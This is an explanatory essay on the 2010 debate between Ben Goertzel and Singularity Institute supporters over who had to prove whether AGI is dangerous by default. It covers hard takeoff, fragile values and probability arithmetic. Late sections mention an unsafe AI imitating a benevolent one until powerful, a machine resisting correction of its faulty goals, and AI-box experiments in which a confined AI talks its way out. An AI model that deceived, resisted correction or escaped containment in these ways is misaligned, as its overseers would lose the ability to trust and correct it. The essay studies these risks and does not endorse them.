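# Who had to prove what in the 2010 dispute over whether advanced AGI is dangerous by default

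## What was the 2010 dispute about, and what is a burden of proof?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. No such machine existed in 2010, but a few small groups were trying to build one. Some of the people who followed their work most closely thought that success would probably end the human race unless the builders first had a design they could prove safe. That October, Ben Goertzel, who led one of the projects, wrote on his blog that he had never seen a clear argument for this view. Its defenders held that he was asking the wrong side for an argument, since anyone who proposes to build such a machine has to show that it is safe. The two sides therefore disagreed about who had to prove their case, as well as about the danger of AGI.

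### The parties

The pessimistic view was centered at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its co-founder and best-known thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He coined the term "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length treatise, Yudkowsky (2001) applied it to AI systems that make plans in the real world and act to benefit people and not harm them, however intelligent they later become. He left the internal design open but excluded any solution that would work only while the machine remained unintelligent or misinformed, because it would fail in the long run. In the 2010 dispute, the term meant an AGI designed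 so that its goals reliably stay good for people.

The treatise also explains why the Institute thought the matter urgent. In a "hard takeoff", a machine improves itself from roughly human intelligence, or less, to far beyond it. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take days or hours, which would leave people little chance to correct a mistake. He wrote that the first AI to do this "had better be a Friendly AI".

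Goertzel endorsed Yudkowsky's treatise in its front matter, calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". He was then chief technology officer of Webmind, a company where, by his account, 45 people had worked on AGI. He later ran a second company, Novamente, and continued to refine a design that he had begun in about 1996. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente jointly provided seed money for OpenCog, an open-source project to turn the design into working software. Goertzel (2010) writes in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he took the title of Director of Research at the Institute while it was funding OpenCog, but directed no other research there. The connection weakened when Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as the Institute's head. Goertzel gave up the title after the Institute decided that OpenCog was no longer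 within its focus, but he stayed on as an adviser.

These ties affect how far one should trust his complaint. Goertzel had spoken at the Institute's conferences and said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, so he was less likely than a newcomer to have missed an argument simply by not looking. But he also had a lot to lose, because anyone who accepted the Institute's view in full would have to conclude that OpenCog should stop. The quarrel does not seem to have ended relations between the two sides. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser, the Institute's next executive director, opened a long exchange with Goertzel by listing the points on which they agreed.

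### October and November 2010

The dispute began with a post on 10 October, in which Goertzel announced that he had nearly finished a two-volume book on his AGI design and estimated the cost of building an "AGI toddler", a program with roughly the understanding of a small child, which he could then teach and study. He wanted 33 people for five years, at about $25 million in the United States or perhaps $10 million abroad. He believed that he knew how to build a human-level thinking machine and lacked only the money to do it.

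Later that month Goertzel wrote that readers under the Institute's influence had "swamped" the comments on a recent post about his AI project, almost certainly this one. In his paraphrase, they told him that creating an AGI without proving it Friendly was equivalent to killing everybody, and that they hoped his work would fail. One of them compared going ahead without being completely certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel thought this commenter probably had no direct affiliation with the Institute, but he added that the sentiment was common and that others had written to him privately to express it. Several people then asked him to state his view of the Institute's position properly, and he did so on 29 October.

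By 30 October the post had a thread, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), on Less Wrong, a discussion site where many of the Institute's supporters wrote. On 1 November another post there took up Goertzel's complaint and asked the Institute to publish its reasoning and the probabilities behind it.

### The Scary Idea

Goertzel called the view he was attacking the Institute's "Scary Idea". His careful statement of it was that "progressing toward advanced AGI without a design for 'provably non-dangerous AGI'", or for something closely analogous, such as what the Institute called Friendly AI, "is highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race".

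The wording is Goertzel's. He said that many people had put the idea in different ways and that he was aiming for a fair approximation, and he attributed it to some of the Institute's researchers and the community around them. His wording also changes within the post. In an early, rough version, he writes that extinction is highly likely if anybody trying to build advanced AGI succeeds, leaving out the condition about a safe design. That would make even a Friendly AI deadly, which the Institute plainly did not believe. Later, he describes the Scary Idea as the claim that an AGI without proven safety is "almost sure to kill us all", which is much stronger than "highly likely". Both sides should be held to the careful statement, because someone could have good grounds for thinking extinction highly likely without having any for thinking it almost sure.

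It is just as important to keep the Scary Idea apart from a weaker claim that Goertzel accepted without argument. He agreed that AGI carried significant risks and that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity entirely, and he thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI. Let *A* stand for people building advanced AGI without a provably safe design, and *E* for human extinction as a result. The two claims are then:

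- Weaker claim: P(*E* | *A*) is large enough to take seriously.
- Scary Idea: P(*E* | *A*) is high.

The expression P(*E* | *A*) means the probability of *E* given that *A* happens. Anyone who accepts the Scary Idea must also accept the weaker claim, but the reverse is not true. Someone who puts the probability at one in twenty, for example, accepts the weaker claim and rejects the Scary Idea, even though no engineer would tolerate that risk in a bridge. Goertzel gave no figure of his own, but he insisted that showing a frightening thing to be possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

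### The parts of a burden of proof

A burden of proof has three parts, though people often talk as if it were a single thing that one side has. The duty to argue is the obligation to give reasons when challenged. The standard of proof is how strong those reasons must be. The presumption is what people believe or do while the question is unsettled.

In a murder trial, the prosecution has the duty to argue that the accused killed unlawfully and with malice. It must prove this beyond reasonable doubt, and until it does, the court presumes the accused innocent. In *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, Douglas Walton (2008) discusses a Californian case in which the accused also has a duty to argue for a time, but under an undemanding standard and while still presumed innocent. The defence accepts that the accused killed with malice, but calls a witness who testifies that the victim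 had attacked the accused with a knife. The prosecution answers with a witness who says that the accused had time to run away. Because the accused is the one claiming self-defence, the accused must bring some evidence for it, but doesn't have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecution must still persuade the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the killing was not justified.

Drug licensing in the United States divides the parts of the burden of proof differently. The manufacturer has the duty to argue, and must give the regulator evidence from well-controlled trials. The standard is that the drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks, which is much weaker than proof that it will harm nobody. The company may not sell the drug until the regulator is satisfied. Once the drug is licensed, the presumption reverses, even if the drug itself has not changed. Sales ordinarily continue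 while the regulator investigates a new safety concern, though the company must still answer that concern with evidence.

Goertzel had faced a burden of this kind three weeks before his attack on the Scary Idea. In the post about money, he asked how he could give wealthy backers enough confidence to pay for OpenCog. They would keep their money unless he persuaded them, and he admitted that even his 900-page book offered no "iron-clad irrefutable argument" that the project would succeed. He assumed that he owed them reasons but, sensibly, not a mathematical proof, and he thought an impressive demonstration might satisfy them where the book could not.

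### Presumptions and priors

Most modern writing on presumption goes back to Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century Anglican archbishop who wrote *Elements of Rhetoric*. Whately called a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that a position stands until somebody brings a sufficient reason against it. He denied that this made the position more probable than its rivals. A presumption therefore differs from a prior, which is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence in question. A juror who knows that most people who come to trial are guilty may begin with a high prior of guilt, but must still presume innocence. Yudkowsky's treatise also contains a presumption of this sort. He called it "conservative" for designers to assume that nobody can restrain an AI by force, and a designer can work on that assumption without believing it is probably true.

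Whately's presumptions favoured existing institutions and prevailing opinion. *The Play Of Presumption* (2002), a conference paper on his theory, illustrates this with a student who contests a grade. The professor's grade is presumed right at first, but once the student has given good reasons against it, the professor must reply. Goertzel came close to Whately's reasoning when he remarked that most of the knowledgeable futurists who had encountered the Scary Idea did not accept it, and named the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. If the presumption favours prevailing opinion, then the Institute had the burden of arguing against it.

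But this is a weak foundation. Walton reports that Alfred Sidgwick, a Victorian writer on fallacies who broadly followed Whately, saw that a presumption for existing beliefs might be no more than an appeal to popularity. Later critics complained that Whately gave no clear test for which presumptions are justified. The difficulty is clear in the 2010 dispute, because both sides could claim to be defending the existing state of affairs. AI research was an established practice that had so far gone on without anyone proving it safe, but people had been living in a world without AGI for much longer.

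In Walton's account of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory, a presumption can rest on an agreement between the parties, the standing of an authority, or the plausibility of what is presumed. The last of these makes priors relevant again, since a claim that looks plausible at the start may earn a presumption for that reason, though a prior and a presumption remain different things. Rescher also divided what this report calls the duty to argue into two obligations. Whoever makes the opening claim always has to support it, while the obligation to reply to contrary considerations passes back and forth as each side produces them.

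The burden of proof passed back and forth on Less Wrong. In the *Ben Goertzel* thread, one critic of the Scary Idea began by doubting someone else's claim, but took on a burden of his own when he claimed that no mind could rise beyond a certain level of intelligence without empathy. A supporter of the Institute's view objected that the critic had given no evidence for singling out that hypothesis, and compared him to a detective who picks a name from the phone book and then finds it suspicious that the man has no alibi. The critic called this a useful criticism.

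Rescher's model has a third party who keeps order and decides the outcome, but the AGI dispute had no such person, and nobody set the burdens of proof at the start, as a court would. Walton's earlier account of presumption, designed for ordinary conversation, fits the case better. Under his rules, one speaker asks the other to accept a proposition for now, and the other may accept or refuse. At that point the speaker has to show only that the proposition would be of practical use. Once it is accepted, whoever wants it withdrawn must give a good reason. On this account, a person could ask Goertzel to treat AGI as dangerous for the time being without first proving the Scary Idea, if the request had some practical merit. Goertzel was also free to refuse, as he did.

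### What each side demanded

Goertzel's post never uses the words "burden of proof", so readers have to infer who bore it from what the parties asked of each other. Goertzel put the burden on those who believed the Scary Idea. He invited anyone who knew of a clear logical argument for it to send him the link, and promised to revise his post if one turned up. He wanted an argument that extinction was likely, with careful support for its premises, but he did not ask for certainty. In the meantime, he thought work on AGI should continue "carefully and openly".

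As Goertzel paraphrased them, the commenters placed the burden of proof on him. They wanted him to prove Friendliness before he built anything, and the most extreme comment demanded complete certainty. Goertzel inferred that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should not even publish theoretical papers on how to build an AGI. The commenters were not the Institute, and angry comments seldom express anyone's considered position, so it would be unfair to attribute all of this to the Institute without further evidence.

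The two demands concerned different propositions, so one side's failure to meet its burden did not mean that the other side won. Goertzel wanted an argument that AGI without a provably safe design would probably be fatal, and the commenters wanted a proof that his particular AGI would not be. If the true chance of extinction were one in twenty, Goertzel would be right to reject the Scary Idea, the commenters would be right that he could not prove his machine safe, and neither demand could ever be met. Goertzel described a similar situation in October 2010. He had seen no sound argument for the Scary Idea, and he doubted that anybody could design a practical AGI and prove in advance that it was safe. Whether he should go on building OpenCog in the meantime therefore depended only on which side had the presumption.

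## What did the critics say the Singularity Institute had to show?

Goertzel could find no written argument for the Scary Idea, so he had to put one together from conversations and online material before he could criticize it. He did so in his post of 29 October, which IEET, a think tank on the ethics of emerging technologies, also published.

### The argument Goertzel built

He thought that believers in the Scary Idea mostly relied on four premises:

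- Random minds: a mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. It might ignore them entirely and put their molecules to some other use.
- Fragile value: human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would be likely to drift quickly into having little or no respect for them.
- Hard takeoff: once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
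- Lethal takeoff: unless the AGI starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Together, these premises give what Goertzel called a heuristic argument that an advanced AGI built without a proof of Friendliness would probably go through a hard takeoff and probably end up among the great majority of possible minds, which would not keep humans around. He agreed that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises.

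Even then, it is weaker than it looks. With *A* and *E* as before, and *H* for a hard takeoff, the argument gives a lower limit:

P(*E* | *A*) ≥ P(*H* | *A*) × P(*E* | *A* and *H*)

The premises about random minds and fragile value are reasons for thinking that the last term is high. If "probably" means 70 per cent at each step, the product is 49 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent by this route alone requires roughly 90 per cent at both steps, which is higher than "fairly likely" implies.

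Goertzel assessed each premise. He found the one about random minds "reasonably plausible" but was not convinced. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage crushing other minds, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite. A commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* later objected that anyone who expects intelligence to bring good goals has to defend that expectation, which is a dispute about priors.

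Goertzel disagreed most plainly with the premise that human value is fragile. He called human values fairly robust because they have changed over time and already take many forms, and he expected them to keep changing alongside AGI. One reader in the *Ben Goertzel* thread replied that such changes take generations, while an AGI might remake the world in weeks. Another thought Goertzel had misdescribed the worry. This reader said the main problem was that even roughly human values are very hard to build into a machine, and that most programmers underestimate the difficulty and would settle for something crude. This is a better version of the premise, and Goertzel came close to accepting it. He called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and doubted that anyone could turn Friendliness into a mathematically precise goal. He concluded that people should teach an AGI their values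 by living and working with it. That may well be the best way to teach them, but he admitted that it doesn't guarantee the machine will learn them.

He thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds with any confidence. He considered it very unlikely until a machine had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person. He expected progress towards that point to be fairly gradual, so the builders would have some warning.

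Goertzel also had no strong sense of how likely a hard takeoff was to end well. He thought this depended on features of the machine that researchers would identify over years and decades by experimenting with early AGIs. But he gave his opinion only of an AGI that was "apparently but not provably" friendly, the kind he hoped to build, while the premise covers every takeoff without a proof of Friendliness, including takeoffs by carelessly built machines. Someone could have no idea how Goertzel's machine would behave and still expect carelessly built ones to be deadly.

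He flatly disputed only one of the four premises, the one about fragile value. He said he had no good estimate for the two probabilities in the formula. He had grounds for saying that nobody had shown the Scary Idea to be true, but little basis for saying it was false.

### Possible and likely

Goertzel imagined a supporter of the Institute who admits that nobody has rigorously shown the Scary Idea to be true, but asks, "but what if it IS true?" He answered by distinguishing possible disasters from likely ones. He thought people should keep the Scary Idea in mind along with other dangers, some of them much more definite. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction. Elsewhere in the post, he raised the possibility that aliens are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat it. He argued that nobody can disprove this or put meaningful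 odds on it, and asked whether it was really more outlandish than the Scary Idea.

A reader in the *Ben Goertzel* thread called the distinction "just wrong", arguing that possible and likely differ only in probability and that people know how to reason with probabilities. In the reader's example, continuing with AGI gains one unit of value if all goes well and loses a million if humanity dies out, and the chance of extinction is 1 per cent. The expected result is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000, a loss of about 9,999 units. Even someone who gives this assessment only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise expects to gain the one unit, should expect to lose about 99 units.

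The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't answer Goertzel, who had asked for a reason to believe the Scary Idea. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the Scary Idea is false. At most, the reader has shown that someone might have a reason to stop building AGI without believing the Scary Idea. Whether they would have one depends on the size of the stakes and on what would be lost by a delay, and the example assumes that nothing would be lost.

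Other defenders did the same. On 1 November, Alexander Kruel (2010) took up Goertzel's complaint in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. One reader thought there had been a misunderstanding, and replied that disaster was possible rather than almost certain, and that good engineers design for the worst. A sceptic in the older thread had noticed that most participants seemed to be falling back on this position, and thought it easier to defend. But some still held that disaster was almost certain. One argued that so few of the possible outcomes are good that, without a proof, there is practically no chance of reaching one. Saying only that disaster was possible did not answer Goertzel, since he had accepted that from the start.

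There was a similar dispute over the phrase "the default case", which a reader attributed to Yudkowsky. One reader took it to mean what will most probably happen unless somebody takes specific steps to prevent it. For example, a person who knocks down a beehive will get stung unless he is wearing a bee-keeper's suit. On this reading, calling disaster the default means that it is likely, and that claim needs an argument like any other. The sceptic replied that crashing must then be the default for any new program, although companies test their programs and ship ones that work. Supporters answered that nobody could safely test a machine that might improve itself beyond control during the test. This is a serious answer, but it relies on the premise about hard takeoff, which Goertzel had said nobody had carefully argued for.

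### Why the Institute owed an argument

Goertzel considered his own approach to AGI radical and said that most of his friends in the field respected it but were less enthusiastic about it than he was. He did not object to the Institute's view for being unpopular, but he wrote that, unlike the Institute, he was not telling whole research fields that they were "bound to kill everybody" if they succeeded.

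This is a good reason to think the Institute had a duty to argue its case. Researchers who took the warning seriously would have to give up their work, and if Goertzel was right about what AGI could do for medicine, many other people would lose too. Those who ask for such a sacrifice should give reasons that the people making it can examine. But the same principle gives Goertzel a duty to argue his case. He was proposing to build something that, by his own account, could in the worst case wipe out humanity, and most of humanity would have no say in the matter. If people owe reasons to strangers when they ask them for a sacrifice, they surely also owe reasons to strangers they put at great risk.

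Goertzel also cited the dissent of Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil, and Kruel added the novelist Greg Egan and the great majority of scientists working on AI. Their dissent is a weak basis for a presumption, but it can be evidence, and it counts for more when it comes from someone who knows the argument well than from someone who has never heard it. By that measure Hanson was Goertzel's best example, because he had debated hard takeoff with Yudkowsky at length in public, and anyone could read his reasons.

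Bostrom was a less certain example. A reader in the *Ben Goertzel* thread asked for a reference, and another pointed to Bostrom's paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which warns against AGI that is not friendly. The reply was that this didn't settle the question, because Goertzel urged caution too. The question was whether Bostrom thought projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race unless a theory of Friendly AI came first. Nobody in that exchange cited a passage where Bostrom said or denied this.

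The nearest thing to an answer came from a reader replying to Kruel, who recalled that Bostrom put the chance of AI by 2100 at nearly 50 per cent, and the risk of existential catastrophe, if AI did arrive, at around 20 per cent. This is hearsay, and the 20 per cent covers AI of every design, while the Scary Idea concerns only AI without a provably safe one. Suppose that provably safe designs never kill anybody and that every catastrophe is an extinction. Let *q* be the chance, given that AI arrives, that its builders have no such design. Then

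P(*E* | *A*) = 0.20 / *q*

If *q* is close to 1, the answer is about 20 per cent. It reaches 80 per cent only if *q* is one quarter, meaning Bostrom expected the builders to have a provably safe design three times out of four. That would have been very optimistic in 2010. So if the reader remembered correctly, Goertzel was probably right that Bostrom did not accept the Scary Idea, but Bostrom also thought the danger was far greater than the danger of being eaten by aliens.

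One reader called Yudkowsky highly overconfident, citing a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in which attendees put the existential risk from machine intelligence at 5 per cent. Another pointed out that the two estimates were of different things. The poll estimated the chance that somebody would create AI and that it would turn out unfriendly, while Yudkowsky had estimated the chance that an AI would be unfriendly if Goertzel's company, Novamente, finished first. A person could consistently give a low figure for the first and a very high figure for the second. The disagreement of informed people was a good reason to want the Institute's argument in writing, but it could not show what was wrong with an argument that nobody had yet laid out.

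### What Kruel asked for

Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, described himself as a supporter of the Institute and a donor who wanted to find the best arguments against it before more eloquent critics did. He said he had no formal education beyond primary school. He had raised his doubts by mid-August in a post called *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, and Goertzel's complaint prompted him to say exactly what would resolve them.

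He wanted the Institute, or anyone else convinced of the Scary Idea, to state "concisely and mathematically" the decision procedure that had led them to make Friendly AI their top priority. He also wanted them to give their subjective probabilities and show how they had arrived at those numbers rather than others. His models were Hanson's estimate for the simulation argument and an assessment of asteroid deflection by the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok.

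Kruel also wanted the paper to compare AI with other existential risks and to weigh the harm that might come from slowing AI research. He wanted it to consider how likely AI was to develop gradually and controllably, and whether an AI might be neither friendly nor hostile but inert, with no will to do anything. He asked whether intelligence would be dangerous without some further technology such as advanced nanotechnology, and whether provably safe AGI was feasible. He also wanted the paper to discuss why astronomers had seen no signs of runaway AIs, which they might expect to see if such AIs were a common fate of civilizations. Finally, he asked for a clear statement of what the Institute expected AGI researchers to do, and why.

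Kruel accepted that the Institute's claims could serve as "an urge to caution", but he did not find them compelling, because nobody could recalculate the estimates without the variables and formulas behind them. He said he would ask for the same information from someone who warned that a particle collider would destroy the world.

Kruel asked for much more than Goertzel did, so the Institute could have satisfied Goertzel completely and left most of Kruel's request unanswered. Goertzel wanted an argument that P(*E* | *A*) is high. Kruel wanted to know why Friendly AI should come before everything else, and a high P(*E* | *A*) is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Friendly AI research would be a poor use of money if extinction were 90 per cent likely and no research could change this, but it might be the best use of money in the world if extinction were 5 per cent likely and a little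 research could halve the risk.

### Pointers to existing work

Many of the replies to both men were suggestions for further reading. In the *Ben Goertzel* thread, one participant said that if nobody could refute Goertzel with a single link to a well-structured argument, the Institute should make writing one a high priority. The best candidate anyone offered was Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The person who suggested it conceded that the argument was too large to set out fully in one paper, and a sceptic who went through the paper's 44 pages found little that resembled what Goertzel wanted. The next suggestion, Yudkowsky's post *What I Think, If Not Why*, was inadequate because, as its title indicates, it gives his views without the reasons for them.

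Somebody else recommended Kaj Sotala's two-page paper, *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, as a good summary of the danger. But Sotala replied in the thread that it dealt with how an AGI might become more powerful than humanity, which corresponds to Goertzel's premise about hard takeoff. The goals the AGI would then have were a separate issue.

Kruel got similar answers. One reader said that Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson and his long series of essays on Less Wrong had already dealt several times with every point on the list except the one about the empty sky. Kruel replied that nobody could expect AI researchers to read hundreds of posts, most of them about something else, to find out why they should change their work. He said they needed a summary first and could read further if it persuaded them. The reader agreed that the Institute should improve its presentation.

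These replies show that Goertzel's complaint was slightly exaggerated. One participant in the older thread found it odd that he had needed to construct the argument, since his version matched what the participant had been reading on the site. If he could reconstruct it so accurately, its parts must have been available. But Goertzel had asked for the premises and careful support for them, and a reading list did not supply that support when each work on it covered only one premise or stated a conclusion without the reasons. Someone who had read all of this material might reasonably have come to believe the Scary Idea. The Institute still could not meet its duty to argue for the idea by referring critics to all of the material, especially when one of them had already skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject.

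A commenter on the 2012 exchange between Muehlhauser and Goertzel was puzzled by the complaint that nobody had written the argument down, because the commenter found it "simple and direct". The commenter thought that only the first step was speculative and that nobody who already believed in a hard takeoff could refute the rest. But hard takeoff was one of the premises for which Goertzel had seen no careful argument. Several writers later tried to make the whole case at length.

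### A short argument on the spot

One of the people who answered Kruel did not send him elsewhere. This reader, whom others addressed as PJ and who had no association with the Institute, thought that anyone could state the argument briefly, and did so in the thread. In outline it runs:

1. An AI that is as intelligent as a person and able to improve itself will do so if this helps it to achieve its goals, and the improved AI will do the same.
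2. It will therefore become far more intelligent than any human being. To start with, it only has to match a good human programmer while running faster and having plenty of computing power.
3. Greater intelligence brings greater power over the physical world, whether through new technology, better use of resources or the manipulation of people.
4. People are bad at predicting minds that differ from their own, and they cannot control what they cannot predict.
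5. The AI will care only about what its programmers put into it, and no simple principle captures everything that people care about. It may therefore destroy things that matter to them without intending any harm.

PJ's version is better than Goertzel's in one respect, because it relies on programmers making mistakes instead of someone picking a mind at random. Its weakness is that PJ concluded from the lack of control that such a machine would be "potentially dangerous", which Goertzel had never denied.

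PJ later made a much stronger claim, that avoiding disaster by luck was about as likely as hitting a golf ball in a random direction from a random place on Earth and getting a hole in one. If so, disaster would be likely for builders who relied on luck alone. But Goertzel intended to study the ethics of early AGIs and adjust his designs accordingly, and the comparison doesn't show how much this would improve his chances.

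Kruel also argued that people who could build a self-improving machine and explain to it what a paperclip is could surely tell it to make ten paperclips and then stop. PJ answered that programmers constantly fail to say what they mean. In PJ's example, programmers tell a machine to make people happy and explain that happy people smile, and the machine might then do something horrible to people's faces. Both points are plausible, but neither Kruel nor PJ had evidence about how much the skill needed to build such a machine would also help its builders limit it.

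Another participant asked how intelligent a machine had to be to start a hard takeoff. If it had to be dozens of times as intelligent as a person, the participant argued, OpenCog had no more chance of starting one than the Wright brothers had of building a Boeing 777. PJ replied that whether Goertzel should stop work on OpenCog was a different question, but it was the one that the angry comments on Goertzel's blog had originally raised.

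PJ had also said that most people reject the argument because of cognitive biases. Goertzel found this ironic, since Hanson, who rejected the argument, had run the blog Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky. He suggested that believers might themselves be biased by fear of the unknown and the pleasure of belonging to a self-congratulatory group. Neither claim about bias affects whether the argument is sound.

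He then admitted that he strongly suspected a hard takeoff was "extremely likely" once an AGI reached the level of a smart human computer scientist, unless somebody had given it goals that worked against this. This went well beyond what he had said in his post. But he did not claim to have a compelling argument for it, and he thought all the writing on Less Wrong had established only that the probability was significantly above zero. On hard takeoff, at least, he and the Institute's supporters disagreed more about what anyone could justifiably claim yet than about what was true.

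### Would the numbers only have been guesses?

One reader replied instead that Kruel had asked for something nobody could provide, because there was no mathematics behind the probabilities. The Institute could divide the problem into parts and multiply the estimates, but each estimate would still be an intuitive guess, because there would be no data until AGI either destroyed humanity or didn't. The reader suspected that the Institute withheld its figures because they would only give its opponents something to attack.

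Kruel answered that he wanted a formula into which people could put their own values. He didn't need figures that would survive academic review. Another critic said that if the numbers put into a formula were made up, the result would be too.

The warning was fair, but it weakens the Institute's position more than Kruel's. Without good grounds for the separate probabilities, nobody can justify saying that their product is high. Supporters could not reasonably call extinction "highly likely" while refusing to discuss how likely each step was because any answer would be a guess. Goertzel would have liked to see the formal version, but he predicted that the premises were so uncertain that the conclusion would be too, and that it would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency.

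In January 2011, the physicist Michael Nielsen divided the question into conditional probabilities in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* and gave a range for each. He thought a reasonable person could put the chance that human-level machines would bootstrap themselves to much greater intelligence between 0.1 and 0.9, and the chance that this would then transform the world between 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying the two gives a 2 to 81 per cent chance of both happening, assuming that somebody builds human-level machines.

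Such a wide range bears out Goertzel's prediction, but it is still informative. People could survive in a transformed world, so the probability of extinction by this route must be lower still. Anyone who accepts Nielsen's limits therefore cannot call extinction by this route "almost sure", and can call it highly likely only by choosing figures near the top of every range. The format also helps people find where they disagree. Two people who give 0.1 and 0.9 for the bootstrapping step know to argue about that step, even if both figures are guesses.

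Another participant said that, in their professional opinion about how people reason, the paper would not be useful, but that they would be happy for Kruel to attempt it. Kruel said he didn't have the education. The offer may have been friendly, but it would have left Kruel, a critic, to construct the case he was asking its believers to make. Goertzel had already had to do the same.

### What believers owe to other people

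The most direct refusal came from a reader called Wedrifid in the *Ben Goertzel* thread, who told Kruel that the Institute and its supporters could rationally believe the Scary Idea without making him understand it, though better documentation might be desirable. Kruel called this ridiculous. He replied that he had never said they were obliged to explain themselves in general, only that they had to if they wanted people like him to take them seriously. He had no way of telling whether their confidence was justified unless they could explain why they held such an extreme belief.

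Both were right, because they were talking about different things. A woman who remembers spending the evening alone at home can be quite sure she did not commit a burglary across town, even if she has nothing to show the police. Her belief is reasonable, but the police would be equally reasonable not to rely on it. Similarly, a member of the Institute might have had good grounds for the Scary Idea after years of reading and conversation. Those grounds could justify the member's own choice of career, but they could not give Goertzel a reason to abandon his until he could examine them.

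How much the Institute had to show therefore depended on what it wanted from others, and its supporters disagreed about this. One person who replied to Kruel believed that the Institute was not asking Goertzel to stop, and claimed only that its own research was more urgent than his. Friendly AI research was useful, this reader argued, if an unfriendly AI might be dangerous, and urgent if the probability of a hard takeoff was above about 2 per cent. That is a sensible way to defend a research programme, and Goertzel would probably not have objected, since he said that he had no quarrel with the Institute's existence or most of its activities. But another reader observed that people often called for AGI researchers to slow down, stop publishing or go without funding in the name of Friendliness. A 2 per cent chance of a hard takeoff does not by itself justify any of these demands.

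Asking for money falls somewhere in between. In a conversation between Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who favoured the Institute's work, argued that human intelligence had already disrupted the whole planet, so vastly greater intelligence would surely change it completely. He concluded that the burden of proof had shifted to those who said that the Institute's activities "cannot be useful". That standard is much too high for critics, because hardly anyone could prove that a charity's work cannot be useful. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, also had other important problems to consider, and a donor in that position needs something like the comparison that Kruel had asked for.

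Goertzel was building an AGI, not donating to the institute, and the commenters on his blog wanted him to give up a project he had spent much of his career on. To justify that, they needed either the argument he had asked for or a reason why someone building an AGI should have to wait even without that argument.

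## Why were AGI builders asked to prove safety first, and could they have done it?

The defenders did offer such a reason, drawn from ordinary programming. Programs nearly always contain faults that their programmers did not foresee, and programmers find most of them by running the program. If an AGI could improve itself beyond anyone's control the first time it ran, its builders would find the fault too late, so they would have to establish that the machine was safe before they switched it on.

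### Faults and first runs

A sceptic had asked whether crashing was the "default" for new software. A reader in the *Ben Goertzel* thread replied that, by default, a program has faults in whatever parts nobody has specifically tested, because people are bad at predicting what a complex program will do outside the situations they had in mind. The reader said this was true even of accounting software, and that in a self-improving AGI the untested parts would include the ones meant to stop it from killing everybody.

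The sceptic asked whether the machine could repair its own faults, as some programming tools already do in a small way. The reader answered that a machine with a faulty repair routine would have to use that same routine to repair itself. It might also disagree with its programmers about what counts as a fault. The reader recalled a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer knows that its creator wants to reach the stars, notices that he has set a course for a planet, and corrects what it takes to be a mistake. Another participant added that a machine with a fault in its goals would not want to fix it.

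The analogy with software is weaker than it looks, because most faults make a program worse at its job, and a machine with many such faults could not outwit anybody. A catastrophe would require the builders to get the machine's intelligence right but its goals wrong. There is some reason to expect this, because builders notice when a machine is stupid and keep working until it isn't, but they might not notice that a clever machine has slightly the wrong goal. The machine might even hide this from them. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Institute, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) warned that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, since it could not pursue its goals if people destroyed it first.

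One participant in the thread thought it was crazy to say that nobody should test an AGI, and asked whether the people behind the idea were programmers. The answer was that builders could safely test the components one at a time. But a responsible programmer would also test the whole system before shipping it, and that was the dangerous test. Someone else made the same point about medicine. Nobody needs a formal proof that a new drug is harmless, because a laboratory can try it on rats, but if that trial might poison every living thing, demanding proof would no longer seem mad.

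The sceptic replied that people who could build an intelligent machine could surely contain it during a test. Supporters tended to answer with Yudkowsky's "AI-box" experiments, in which a person playing a confined AI tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. The sceptic pointed out that nobody would leave a superintelligence free to talk to a single guard who held the key. That is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it doesn't show that better confinement would work. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that an unfriendly AI smarter than humans was probably a total loss for humanity, even if it was locked in a basement with only a text terminal.

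The sceptic also complained that the word "default" made disaster sound likely without committing anyone to a probability that critics could attack. The supporters defined a default as what happens unless somebody prevents it, which makes the claim clearer but also narrower. Let *N* stand for people building advanced AGI with no precautions. P(*E* | *N*) could be very high while P(*E* | *A*) was low, because the builders in *A* lack only a provably safe design and may have taken every other precaution they could think of. Similarly, a person who drives with closed eyes will crash by default, but most drivers arrive safely even though they cannot prove in advance that they will. To get from this default to the Scary Idea, the supporters also had to show that precautions short of a proof would hardly help.

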